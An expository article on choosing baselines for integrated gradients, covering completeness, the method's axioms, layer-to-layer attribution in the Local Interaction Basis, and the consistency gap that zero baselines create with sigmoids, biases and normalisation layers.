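# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients: zero, the dataset mean, and consistency across layers

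## What does integrated gradients compute, and why does it need a baseline?

Integrated gradients explains a number that a neural network computes by dividing it among the inputs of the computation. Each input's share is called its attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method as a way to find out, for example, which pixels led an image classifier to its label. The method measures every input from a starting point, called the baseline, which the user must choose, and the attributions depend on that choice. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Researchers have since applied the method inside networks, to explain the numbers in one layer by the numbers in the layer before it. Hidden layers, those between input and output, have no agreed baseline.

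### Networks and gradients

A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, its bias. It then applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the result. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Two others are the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and tanh, which maps it to one between −1 and 1. For example, if a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, and receives the activations 1 and 3, it computes 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 and outputs 0. Training changes the weights and biases but not the activation function.

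Without activation functions, a network would reduce to one weighted sum, and each input's contribution would be its value times its weight. In a nonlinear network, the obvious substitute for the weight is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. But the gradient describes the function only near the current input, which can be badly misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, and the whole increase must be due to x, the only input. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input attributes none of the increase to x.

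Real networks flatten in the same way, which is called saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, for a series of images that run from the baseline to the full photograph. The score for the correct class climbs early in the series and then hardly moves. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) that the gradient can also overstate an input's contribution. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 1.5, the output is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 1.5, three times the output.

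### The formula and completeness

Both errors come from reading the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients averages it along a line instead. Let F be the function, x the input and b the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) travels in a straight line from b to x. The attribution to input i is

A_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

The attribution to input i is the difference between the input and its baseline value, times the average slope of F with respect to that input along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over half the line and 0 over the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. For ReLU(x − 1), with baseline 0 and input 1.5, the slope is 0 over the first two thirds of the line and 1 over the remaining third, so the attribution is 1.5 × ⅓ = 0.5.

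In each case the attribution equals the change in the output. With several inputs the sum of the attributions equals it:

A_1 + A_2 + … + A_n = F(x) − F(b)

This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write g(α) = F(b + α(x − b)) for the output along the line, so that g(0) = F(b) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the derivative of g at α is the sum over all inputs of (x_i − b_i) times ∂F/∂x_i, evaluated at b + α(x − b). Integrating the derivative from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(b). Integrating the sum term by term gives the attributions, so they add up to F(x) − F(b). This also holds for a ReLU network, as long as the line crosses the network's kinks only at isolated points.

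Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs, and the baseline strongly affects that division. Take F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 · x_2 at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. With the baseline (0, 0), the line from baseline to input runs through the points (2α, 3α) for α from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x_1 is x_2, which averages 1.5 along the line, and x_1 moves by 2, so its attribution is 3. The slope with respect to x_2 is x_1, which averages 1, and x_2 moves by 3, so its attribution is also 3.

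If the baseline moves to (0, 2), the output there is still 0, so the total to divide is still 6. The line from the baseline to the input is now (2α, 2 + α). Along it, the slope with respect to x_1 averages 2.5 and x_1 again changes by 2, so x_1 receives 5. The slope with respect to x_2 averages 1 and x_2 changes by only 1, so x_2 receives 1. The split was even before and is now five to one, although the function, the input and the total are the same. With the baseline (1, 1), the total also changes, to 6 − 1 = 5, of which x_1 receives 2 and x_2 receives 3.

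Each of these divisions is calculated correctly, but each explains a different comparison. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats this as a possible advantage of the method, since an explicit baseline makes clear which comparison the attributions explain. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people hold something responsible for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. An input can't be removed directly from a network, because it must have some value each time the network runs, so the baseline provides a value to represent its absence. An input equal to its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly 0, however steeply the function changes with that input, so black pixels get no credit under a black baseline. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), so they account for the output itself only if F(b) is 0 or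 close to it.

### Computing the integral

For most networks nobody can solve the integral exactly, so Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with a sum. They compute the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, average the results, and multiply by x_i − b_i. They report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The product x_1 · x_2 shows how the error shrinks as m grows. With the baseline (0, 0) and points at α = 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, the attributions add up to 6 × (1 + 1/m), which is 6.6 with 10 points, 6.3 with 20, and 6.02 with 300.

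Completeness also provides a check on the numerical integration. If the sum of the attributions is not close to F(x) − F(b), the user should increase m. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the discrepancy is exactly the error of the numerical integral. However, the check covers only the total, and errors in individual attributions can cancel. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies the method to models of the earth system, therefore tracks both the percentage error in the total and the correlation between attributions computed with m and 2m steps as m grows.

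### The axioms, and where they came from

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms, which are properties they believed any attribution method should have. They didn't rely on experiments because, with every empirical test they could think of, they couldn't tell whether a strange result came from the attribution method, the network, or the altered data used in the test.

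Two of these make up most of the case against rival methods. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail this at x = 2 in the example above. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a pair of such networks for which DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards layer by layer, give different attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole.

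They also require completeness and three other properties. An input that the function does not depend on must receive an attribution of 0. If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). Two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values and equal baselines must receive equal attributions (symmetry). Some critics dispute this list, particularly completeness.

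Many methods satisfy most of these axioms. What Sundararajan and colleagues call a path method can follow any path from b to x, straight or bent, adding up the gradient times the step for each input along the way. They show that the straight line is the only single path that satisfies symmetry. If averages over several paths are allowed, the Shapley–Shubik method also satisfies the axioms. It switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all possible orders. The two methods can give different answers. For min(x_1, x_2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), x_1 is smaller all along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1. Shapley–Shubik gives each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until the second switch and each input is switched second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one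 answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is the computation it requires, since the number of orders grows as the factorial of the number of inputs.

The mathematics comes from economics, where the problem is to divide the cost of a shared project among its users. In that setting, x lists the users' demands, F(x) is the cost of meeting them, and an attribution is one user's bill. The straight-line rule is the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974. A cost-sharing rule is additive if the bill for two projects together is the sum of the separate bills. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that additive rules are sums of path methods if they charge nothing to a user whose demand has no effect on the cost. Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem to support their claim that only path methods satisfy their axioms.

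The theorem does not transfer as directly as they supposed. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that in Friedman's setting extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody's bill is negative, whereas a network's output can fall as an input grows. They show that the uniqueness claim is false as stated, because a path that doubles back on itself also satisfies the axioms. For example, suppose the path for x_1 · x_2 first goes around the square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), then runs straight to (1, 1). On the detour x_2 gains 1 and x_1 loses 1. The straight run adds ½ to each, which leaves x_1 with −½ and x_2 with 1½. These attributions correctly sum to 1, but x_1's is negative even though increasing x_1 never lowers the product anywhere on the square. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the claim by adding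 an axiom that forbids negative attributions when the function never decreases on the way from b to x.

The economic setting also differs from a network in that its baseline doesn't have to be chosen. The baseline is zero demand, which can actually occur, means the same thing to everyone, and costs nothing.

### From outputs to hidden layers

In 2018 several groups began to study how much the units inside a network contribute to its output. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues cut a network in two at a chosen layer and averaged the gradient of the output with respect to each unit there. Their measure leaves out how far the unit's activation moved, and Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that it can get the sign wrong. If a hidden unit computes −x and the network outputs that value, increasing x from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to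 −1, but the averaged gradient gives the unit a score of +1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed conductance in its place. They keep the baseline and the straight line at the network's input, and use the chain rule to calculate how much of the attribution flows through each hidden unit. The conductances in any one hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(b). Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that conductance is a path method applied to the hidden layer. The formula can be applied at any layer, not only at the network's input. As the input moves in a straight line, the hidden activations trace a path that is usually curved, and conductance accumulates gradients along it. The baseline image determines where the hidden path starts, so a user who has chosen a black image doesn't need to choose a separate baseline for the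 hidden layer.

That changes when the straight line runs through the hidden layer itself. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with ten steps in Pythia-70M, a small language model, to find which internal features make it continue "The teacher" with "is" rather than "are". For the other end of the line, they used the model's activations for "The teachers", or zero when an input had no such partner.

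Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, working at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the other end of the calculation too. They explained each activation in a layer, and not the network's output, by the activations in the layer before. Let a be the vector of activations in one layer, and F the layer map that turns it into the next layer's activations. The attribution of unit i in the next layer to unit j in this one is

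A_ij = (a_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_i/∂a_j (b + α(a − b)) dα

Only the notation has changed, so the proof of completeness still holds, and for each i the attributions add up to F_i(a) − F_i(b). Two layers of 100 units each give 10,000 attributions for a single input. Bushnaq and colleagues averaged such attributions over a dataset and used the averages to draw a network as a graph of strong and weak connections.

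The baseline b is now a point in a space of activations, where the reasons for choosing a black image do not apply. The network could receive a black image as input, and people recognise it as a picture of nothing, but nobody gave a hidden unit's scale a meaning in advance. For a ReLU unit, one can at least argue that 0 means "feature absent", and Lundstrom and colleagues switch such units off by setting them to 0 for that reason. This argument does not work for a sigmoid unit, which never outputs 0.

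Even the position of zero is partly arbitrary. Suppose a unit has activation 2 and feeds a unit that computes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. We could add 5 to the activation and compensate by changing the receiving unit's bias from 1 to −14. The receiving unit would still compute 3 × 7 − 14 = 7, and the network's output would be the same for every input. But the attribution measured from zero would rise from 6 to 21.

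Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short 2024 post that sets out the reasoning behind the layer-to-layer formula, adds an axiom because a vector of hidden activations can be described in any set of coordinates. The axiom is that if the coordinates are rotated so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should receive the whole attribution. The post sketches an argument that adding this axiom leaves the straight line as the only possible path. The axiom does not determine where the path starts, since a rotation leaves the origin where it was. The post names two candidates for the starting point, zero and the mean activation over a dataset, and Apollo Research admits it has no principled way to choose between them.

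## When do attributions between layers add up to the activations?

Apollo Research's difficulty with the baseline came from an axiom in its own post. Bushnaq, Mendel, Hänni and Heimersheim define completeness as the requirement that the attributions for a unit sum to the value of its activation. Sundararajan and colleagues only required the attributions to sum to a difference, F(x) − F(b). In a footnote, the Apollo team bring their definition closer to this one by explaining that activations are already relative to some baseline, so a unit's "value" is its distance from that baseline.

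The definitions agree only if each hidden layer's baseline equals F(b), the value of the layer map F at the previous layer's baseline b. Each hidden layer's activations appear in two calculations. The first attributes them to the previous layer, and these attributions sum to the activations' distance from F(b). The second attributes the next layer's activations to them, and measures their distance from their own layer's baseline. The formula doesn't guarantee that the two distances start from the same point.

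The post points out that a layer's baseline can differ from the layer map's value at the previous layer's baseline for both of the usual choices. If every baseline is zero, a layer of sigmoid units doesn't output zero when its input is zero. If every baseline is the dataset mean, the mean of a layer often differs from the layer map's value at the previous layer's mean. Some researchers rewrite biases as weights on an extra activation that always equals 1. The post leaves open whether that activation should also have a baseline of zero, but mostly uses zero for simplicity.

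### The consistency gap

The size of the mismatch follows from completeness in a few lines. As before, a and b are one layer's activations and their baseline. Let a′ = F(a) be the activations in the next layer, and b′ that layer's own baseline. For unit i of the next layer, completeness gives

A_i1 + A_i2 + … + A_in = F_i(a) − F_i(b) = a′_i − F_i(b)

The next step of the chain takes the activation's distance from its own baseline, which is a′_i − b′_i. Subtracting the sum of the attributions from this distance leaves

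(a′_i − b′_i) − (a′_i − F_i(b)) = F_i(b) − b′_i

The activation cancels, leaving the consistency gap of unit i, F_i(b) − b′_i, which is the layer map's output at the old baseline minus the new baseline. If the gap is positive, the attributions fall short of a′_i − b′_i by that amount, and if it is negative, they overshoot. The attributions add up for every unit only if b′ = F(b), a condition called layer consistency. Each unit's gap must be zero, since a surplus at one unit doesn't make up for a shortfall at another.

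The same condition is simpler if we measure each layer's activations relative to its baseline, using u = a − b. The layer map becomes G(u) = F(b + u) − b′, both baselines become zero, and the gap is G(0). The attributions sum to G(u) − G(0), so they add up to G(u) only if G(0) = 0. This always holds in cost sharing because zero demand costs nothing, so dividing up the difference in cost from zero demand also divides up the full cost.

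Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline b at which the network's output is near zero. This is a version of the same condition for a chain with a single step, where the output has baseline 0 and the gap is F(b). They had only one number to bring close to zero, which a black image did for image classifiers, whereas a user working between hidden layers has to match a whole vector at every step.

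Completeness holds within each step for any b, so a consistency gap is a mismatch between two steps that are each correct on their own. The post calls this a consistency problem with the completeness axiom "across layers".

The usual check on the numerical integration compares the sum of the attributions with F(a) − F(b), and it will pass however large the consistency gap is. A user who instead compares the sum with the activation will see a discrepancy, and may try to remove it by adding more integration points, which can't work. The gap equals the layer map's value at b minus b′, so finding it takes one evaluation of the map, no gradients and, once the baselines are known, no data.

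### A two-step example

Suppose a network has one unit in each layer. An input z feeds a hidden unit h = sigmoid(z), which feeds an output y = sigmoid(2h). For z = 2, the hidden activation is h = 0.881 and the output is y = 0.853. The baseline is zero for z, h and y.

In the first step, z moves from 0 to 2. The slope of the sigmoid averages 0.1904 over that range, so the attribution of h to z is 2 × 0.1904 ≈ 0.381. Completeness requires this value, since sigmoid(2) − sigmoid(0) = 0.881 − 0.5 = 0.381. But h is 0.881 away from its own baseline, so the attribution falls 0.5 short of that difference.

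In the second step, h moves from 0 to 0.881. The slope of y with respect to h averages 0.401, which gives an attribution of 0.881 × 0.401 = 0.353. The output is 0.853, so the attribution is again 0.5 less than the output. The gap is 0.5 in both steps because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its weighted input is 0.

We could close the first gap by moving the baseline of h to 0.5, but this would also move the starting point of the second step and change the second gap, so the baselines have to be consistent along the whole chain.

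### A constant error

If the baselines are the same for every data point, so is the gap, because neither F_i(b) nor b′_i depends on a. Each unit has one constant. Here is the first step of the example for four inputs:

| z | h | Attribution of h to z | Consistency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | −0.381 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.493 | 0.5 |

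A constant error is harmless if we only want to know why h is larger for one input than for another, because the constant cancels. Between z = 0 and z = 2, for example, the activation and the attribution both rise by 0.381. Across a dataset, the sum of a unit's attributions changes from one input to another by exactly as much as its activation does.

The constant can also be a separate term. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) does this for whole networks, writing an output as a constant plus one contribution per input. For DeepLIFT, the constant is the output at the reference input. Similarly, we can write h = 0.5 + 0.381, where 0.5 is not attributed to any upstream unit. I think users with a nonzero gap should at least do this, since the constant is exact and needs computing only once per unit.

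But the constant causes problems when activations and attributions are compared directly. The attribution is about half of the activation at z = 5, 43% of it at z = 2, and zero at z = 0. At z = −2 the activation is positive but its attribution is negative, which is a reasonable explanation of why h is below 0.5 but a very odd explanation of why h is above 0.

The gap also differs between units, so ranking them by attribution can give a different order from ranking them by activation. Suppose the same layer contains a ReLU unit with weight 0.25 and no bias. For z = 2, its output and attribution are both 0.5, since its gap is zero. The sigmoid unit has a larger activation (0.881) but a smaller attribution (0.381).

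Bushnaq and colleagues relied on comparisons of this kind when they sorted the connections between two layers by the size of their averaged attributions. They then deleted connections, smallest first, for as long as the network stayed accurate. In a small image classifier, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. They had first rewritten their networks so that every layer returned zero for zero input, which removes the gap. Otherwise, credit could be missing from the connections into some units but not others, and this would not be visible in the sorted list.

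### Passing credit back through several layers

The error stops being constant when a user combines the steps to trace an output back through several layers. Say that hidden unit j has received credit c_j for the output, and we pass this credit back to the layer before in proportion to the attributions. Upstream unit k then receives

c_j × A_jk / (a′_j − b′_j)

If g_j is the gap of unit j, the attributions A_jk sum to a′_j − b′_j − g_j, so the upstream units together receive c_j × (1 − g_j / (a′_j − b′_j)). They receive all of the credit c_j only if g_j is zero. Otherwise a fraction g_j / (a′_j − b′_j) of it is lost, and this fraction depends on the data point even though g_j does not.

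In the example with z = 2, h has a credit of 0.353 for y. The attribution to z covers 0.381 of h's 0.881, so z receives 43% of the credit, or 0.153, and the remaining 0.201 is unassigned. For z = −2, h has a credit of 0.059 and z receives −0.190, which leaves 0.249 unassigned, so a correction calculated for one input would be wrong for the other. The output's own gap of 0.5 is additional.

DeepLIFT, one of the methods that pass credit backwards, rules out this loss by definition. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give every unit a reference activation and require the contributions to a unit to sum to its difference from that reference. They call this summation-to-delta, which *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) identifies as another name for completeness.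 A unit's reference is its function applied to the references of its inputs, or b′ = F(b) in the notation used here, so DeepLIFT had layer consistency seven years before the Apollo Research post. DeepLIFT's chain rule depends on this consistency because it multiplies ratios from successive layers, and the denominator of one ratio has to cancel against the total of the previous one.

Conductance, the method of Dhamdhere and colleagues, avoids the problem in another way. It uses only one baseline, so there is no second one that could be inconsistent with it, and its scores have the same total in every hidden layer, a property known as layerwise conservation. But conductance doesn't measure how strongly each unit in one layer affects each unit in the next.

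### Baselines that change with the input

The gap is constant when the baselines are fixed. If they vary from one data point to another, the gap can vary too, unless the method ties the baselines together. *LIG* (2026) does this in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with one vector for each. Its attention part mixes information from different tokens and passes the result to a small ordinary network, the MLP. In one of *LIG*'s settings, the attention baseline for a given token sets every token's vector equal to that token's own. The MLP's baseline is the attention output at that baseline. It changes with the text, but the gap between attention and MLP is always zero.

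With this setting, the token under study equals its own baseline, so its attribution is 0 even if it matters a great deal. *LIG* replaces the 0 with an estimate: the token's attribution under a zero baseline, rescaled by the ratio of the other tokens' totals under the two baselines. But by completeness, the other tokens' attributions already sum to the whole change in the attention output. Any nonzero estimate therefore makes the total for the attention step wrong by that amount, even though the baselines of the two parts agree.

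Baselines that depend on the input can also make agreement trivial. If each layer's baseline is its actual activations, then b′ = F(b) holds everywhere, every attribution is 0, and the sums match exactly.

Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, passes relevance (its term for credit) backwards through a network using a linear approximation of each layer around a chosen "root point". Any relevance at the root point is not passed on, so the method's inventors recommended a root point where it is zero. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that if the root points may depend on the layer's input, the method can justify any explanation. Their proof doesn't carry over directly to integrated gradients, because deep Taylor decomposition takes gradients of relevances that contain the root points, whereas integrated gradients never differentiates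 its baseline. But a point still shouldn't be chosen only because it leaves no credit unassigned.

Even with fixed baselines, a zero gap doesn't determine how to divide the credit. For the product x_1 · x_2, the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2) are both consistent with a baseline of 0 in the next layer, but they divide the same total differently. Layer consistency determines each later baseline from the one before it, but the first can be chosen freely.

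## Why does a zero baseline fail with sigmoids and biases?

Zero is the simplest baseline because it is the same for every layer and takes no data to compute. With b = 0 and b′ = 0, the consistency gap F(b) − b′ is F(0), so the attributions add up to the activations if and only if every layer maps zero to zero.

A typical layer computes F(a) = f(Wa + c), where W is the weight matrix, c is the bias vector, and f is the activation function. When a is zero, Wa is also zero, so F(0) = f(c). The gap at unit i is therefore f(c_i), which equals f(0) at every unit if the layer has no biases.

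### Activation functions at zero

| Activation function | Formula | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 1 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 | 0.762 |
| GELU | z × Φ(z) | 0 | 0.841 |
| SiLU | z × sigmoid(z) | 0 | 0.731 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | 0.693 | 1.313 |

GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of ReLU that are common in language models. Both multiply their input z by a number between 0 and 1, so both return 0 when z is 0. For GELU, this number is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Softplus is also a smooth variant of ReLU, but it lies above ReLU everywhere and equals ln 2 at 0.

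*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients to measure how much each token in a text contributes to the output of a transformer's MLP, in models such as BERT and GPT-2. The MLP's input is a sum of contributions from different tokens, so the paper treats these contributions as the inputs of the activation function and applies integrated gradients to that step alone. It uses a zero baseline because the activation functions in these models return zero at zero, which means the tokens' shares add up to the function's whole output. A sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so with the same baseline the shares would add up to 0.5 less than the output.

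*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, by Marco Ancona and colleagues, also uses the condition f(0) = 0 in its analysis of ε-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The paper shows that ε-LRP is gradient times input with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. If f(0) = 0, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so ε-LRP implicitly measures from zero. Proposition 3 states that in a network with no biases and with f(0) = 0, ε-LRP gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. This is because a zero input then produces zero at every hidden unit, so the zero baselines are consistent across layers.

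For a sigmoid, the ratio of output to input can be very different from the slope. Suppose a unit's weighted inputs are 1 and −0.99, so z = 0.01 and the sigmoid outputs 0.5025. The slope there is about 0.25, but the ratio is 50.25, so ε-LRP attributes 50.25 and −49.75 to the two inputs. Integrated gradients from zero attributes 0.25 and −0.2475 to them, which add up to 0.0025. This sum excludes the 0.5 that the sigmoid outputs at zero. ε-LRP produces much larger attributions because it also distributes this 0.5 between the inputs.

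Ancona and colleagues saw the effect in practice. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each in ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus versions. They set random groups of pixels to zero and checked whether the change in the output matched the sum of those pixels' attributions. With sigmoid and softplus, ε-LRP failed, and its attributions were concentrated on a few pixels. They suspected that the ratio caused this, since only the small constant ε stops it from growing without limit as z approaches 0. Poor training doesn't explain the difference, because the networks were about equally good (the four fully connected ones classified 97.9% to 98.1% of the test images correctly). But they applied integrated gradients only to whole networks, so the experiment didn't measure its gaps between hidden layers.

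Rescaling the attributions so they add up to the total is a milder form of the same mistake. *LIG* divides each set of contributions by its sum, so the shares always add up to 1 and no credit is lost as it is passed back. But *LIG* analyses BERT, which has biases in its attention. With a zero baseline, part of an attention output comes from a bias rather than from any token, and the rescaling gives the tokens credit for that part too.

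### Attention, gated units and layer normalisation

Language models rarely use the sigmoid or softplus as the activation function of an MLP, but related functions turn up elsewhere in a transformer.

Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, then applies the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each token's output is the weighted average of vectors, called values, computed from all the tokens. If every token's vector is zero and there are no biases, the values are also zero, so attention as a whole maps zero to zero. The weights are still nonzero, because the scores are equal and each of the N tokens gets a weight of 1/N. With two tokens, each weight is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, which is 0.5 when the difference is zero. Treating the weights as a separate layer therefore causes the same problem as a sigmoid layer.

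If attention has biases, its output for a zero input is a fixed vector. The attention weights always sum to 1, so averaging the values leaves their bias unchanged, whatever the text. Kobayashi and colleagues write the output of attention as a sum of one vector per token and this constant. The constant equals the consistency gap for a zero baseline.

A gated unit multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. In the original version, one is a weighted sum and the other, the gate, is a sigmoid. At a zero baseline the gate is 0.5, but the weighted sum is 0, so the product is 0. SwiGLU, the version in many recent language models, uses SiLU instead of the sigmoid, so both factors are 0. If the weighted sum has a bias of 0.4 but the gate has none, the product at the baseline is 0.2 with a sigmoid and 0 with SiLU.

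Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. For a zero vector, the division would be 0 by 0, so implementations add a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance. The output at zero is then the bias, so the gap is zero if there is no bias.

But zero is still a poor starting point for this step. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so along the line from zero to *a*, the output reaches its final value almost at once and stays there. For example, in a vector of 768 activations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an activation of 1 also has a normalised value of 1, leaving out the learned weights and bias. The integral gives that activation an attribution of 6.4 and the other 767 a total of −5.4. Changing the small constant that prevents division by zero to 10⁻¹²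 hardly affects the output, yet the attributions become 14.5 and −13.5. Each pair adds up to 1, but the sizes depend on a constant whose only purpose is to avoid dividing by zero.

The jump also makes the usual numerical approximation inaccurate. With the constant set to 0.00001, the attributions add up to 0.49 instead of 1 when using 300 evenly spaced points, and to only 0.001 when using ten. RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean and usually has no bias, has the same problem.

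Bushnaq and colleagues split layer normalisation into two steps, though for a different reason. Every activation affects the variance, which affects every output, so a graph of the layer connects every activation to every output. They made the variance a separate feature. The first step computes it and appends it to the activations, and the second uses it to normalise them. This also makes the attributions less extreme. If the variance starts from zero like everything else and the second step divides by its square root, the unit in the example receives 2 from its own activation and −1 from the variance, almost regardless of the small constant.

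In transformers, biases are a more common source of gaps than sigmoids. GPT-2 and BERT have biases in their attention, MLPs and layer normalisation. Meta's Llama models, which use SwiGLU and RMSNorm, have none there, so each of their layers maps zero to zero.

### Leaving a bias on or folding it in

A zero baseline sets a layer's inputs to zero, but the user still has to decide what to do with the bias. Suppose a ReLU unit's weighted inputs sum to 3 and its bias is +1, so it outputs 4. If the bias is kept at the baseline, the unit outputs 1 there, and the inputs receive a total attribution of 3, which is 1 less than the unit's actual output.

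Alternatively, the user can treat the bias as the weight on a constant activation of 1. If this activation also has a baseline of zero, the bias term grows from 0 to its full value along the line, together with the inputs. The unit then outputs 0 at the baseline, the inputs receive 3, the bias receives 1, and the gap is zero.

With a bias of −1, the unit outputs 2. If the bias stays on at the baseline, the unit outputs ReLU(−1) = 0 there, so the attributions to the inputs add up to the full output of 2. The slope is 0 over the first third of the line, until the weighted inputs cancel the bias, and 1 after that. If the user instead treats the bias as an input that also starts at zero, the sum inside the ReLU rises from 0 to 2 and the slope is 1 all the way, so the inputs receive 3 and the bias receives −1.

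| Bias | Output | Bias on: inputs | Bias on: gap | Folded: inputs | Folded: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Folding closes the gap for the positive bias, but it also changes the attributions for the negative bias, where there was no gap. In both cases, each upstream unit's attribution is its weighted input times the average slope, so folding changes the total attribution for a receiving unit's inputs but not their relative sizes. This affects how strong a connection into that unit looks compared with connections into other units.

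Leaving the bias on is the same as giving the constant a baseline of 1, so the constant equals its baseline and receives no credit. This treats the bias as part of the unit, like a threshold that the inputs must overcome, whereas folding with a baseline of zero treats it as one more cause of the activation. Apollo Research left this choice open. I find it more natural to treat a negative bias on a ReLU unit as a threshold, but this can't guarantee consistency, because a positive bias still produces a gap.

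### How the Local Interaction Basis handles biases

Bushnaq and colleagues folded every bias into the weight matrices. They put a 1 at the top of each activation vector and enlarged each weight matrix so that its first column holds the biases and its first row copies the 1 to the next layer. This removed the gap and also let them subtract means with a matrix multiplication.

Their formula applies the activation function to the whole vector, including the constant. This is harmless with ReLU, since ReLU(1) = 1. But GPT2-small, one of the models they studied, uses GELU, which would shrink the constant from 1 to 0.841 after one layer and 0.673 after two. The biases would shrink with it. Any implementation that reproduces the original network's outputs must therefore let the constant bypass the activation function.

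Before looking for features, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract from each activation its mean over the dataset, multiplied by the constant. This step is a matrix multiplication, which maps the zero vector to itself, so a baseline of zero in the new coordinates is also zero in the old ones, not the dataset mean. Suppose an activation is 5 and its mean is 3. Together with the constant, it forms the vector (1, 5), which becomes (1, 2) after centring. The dataset mean is (1, 3), which becomes (1, 0), while the baseline is (0, 0) both before and after centring.

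The attributions depend on whether the baseline is the null vector or the dataset mean with the bias on. Suppose an activation of 5, whose dataset mean is 3, feeds a ReLU unit with weight 2 and bias −7. The unit outputs 10 − 7 = 3. In centred coordinates the activation is 2 and the bias is 6 − 7 = −1, so the unit computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The null vector sets both the centred activation and the constant bias input to zero, so the activation receives 4 and the constant receives −1. From the dataset mean with the bias on, the unit starts at ReLU(6 − 7) = 0 and the activation receives 3.

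Bushnaq and colleagues used both starting points without remarking on it. They ranked connections by attributions measured from the null vector. But when they deleted a connection to test the ranking, they set the centred feature to zero and left the constant at 1. This puts the original activation at its mean. In the example, this deletion lowers the output by 3, but the attribution is 4. The two numbers would agree if the layer were linear.

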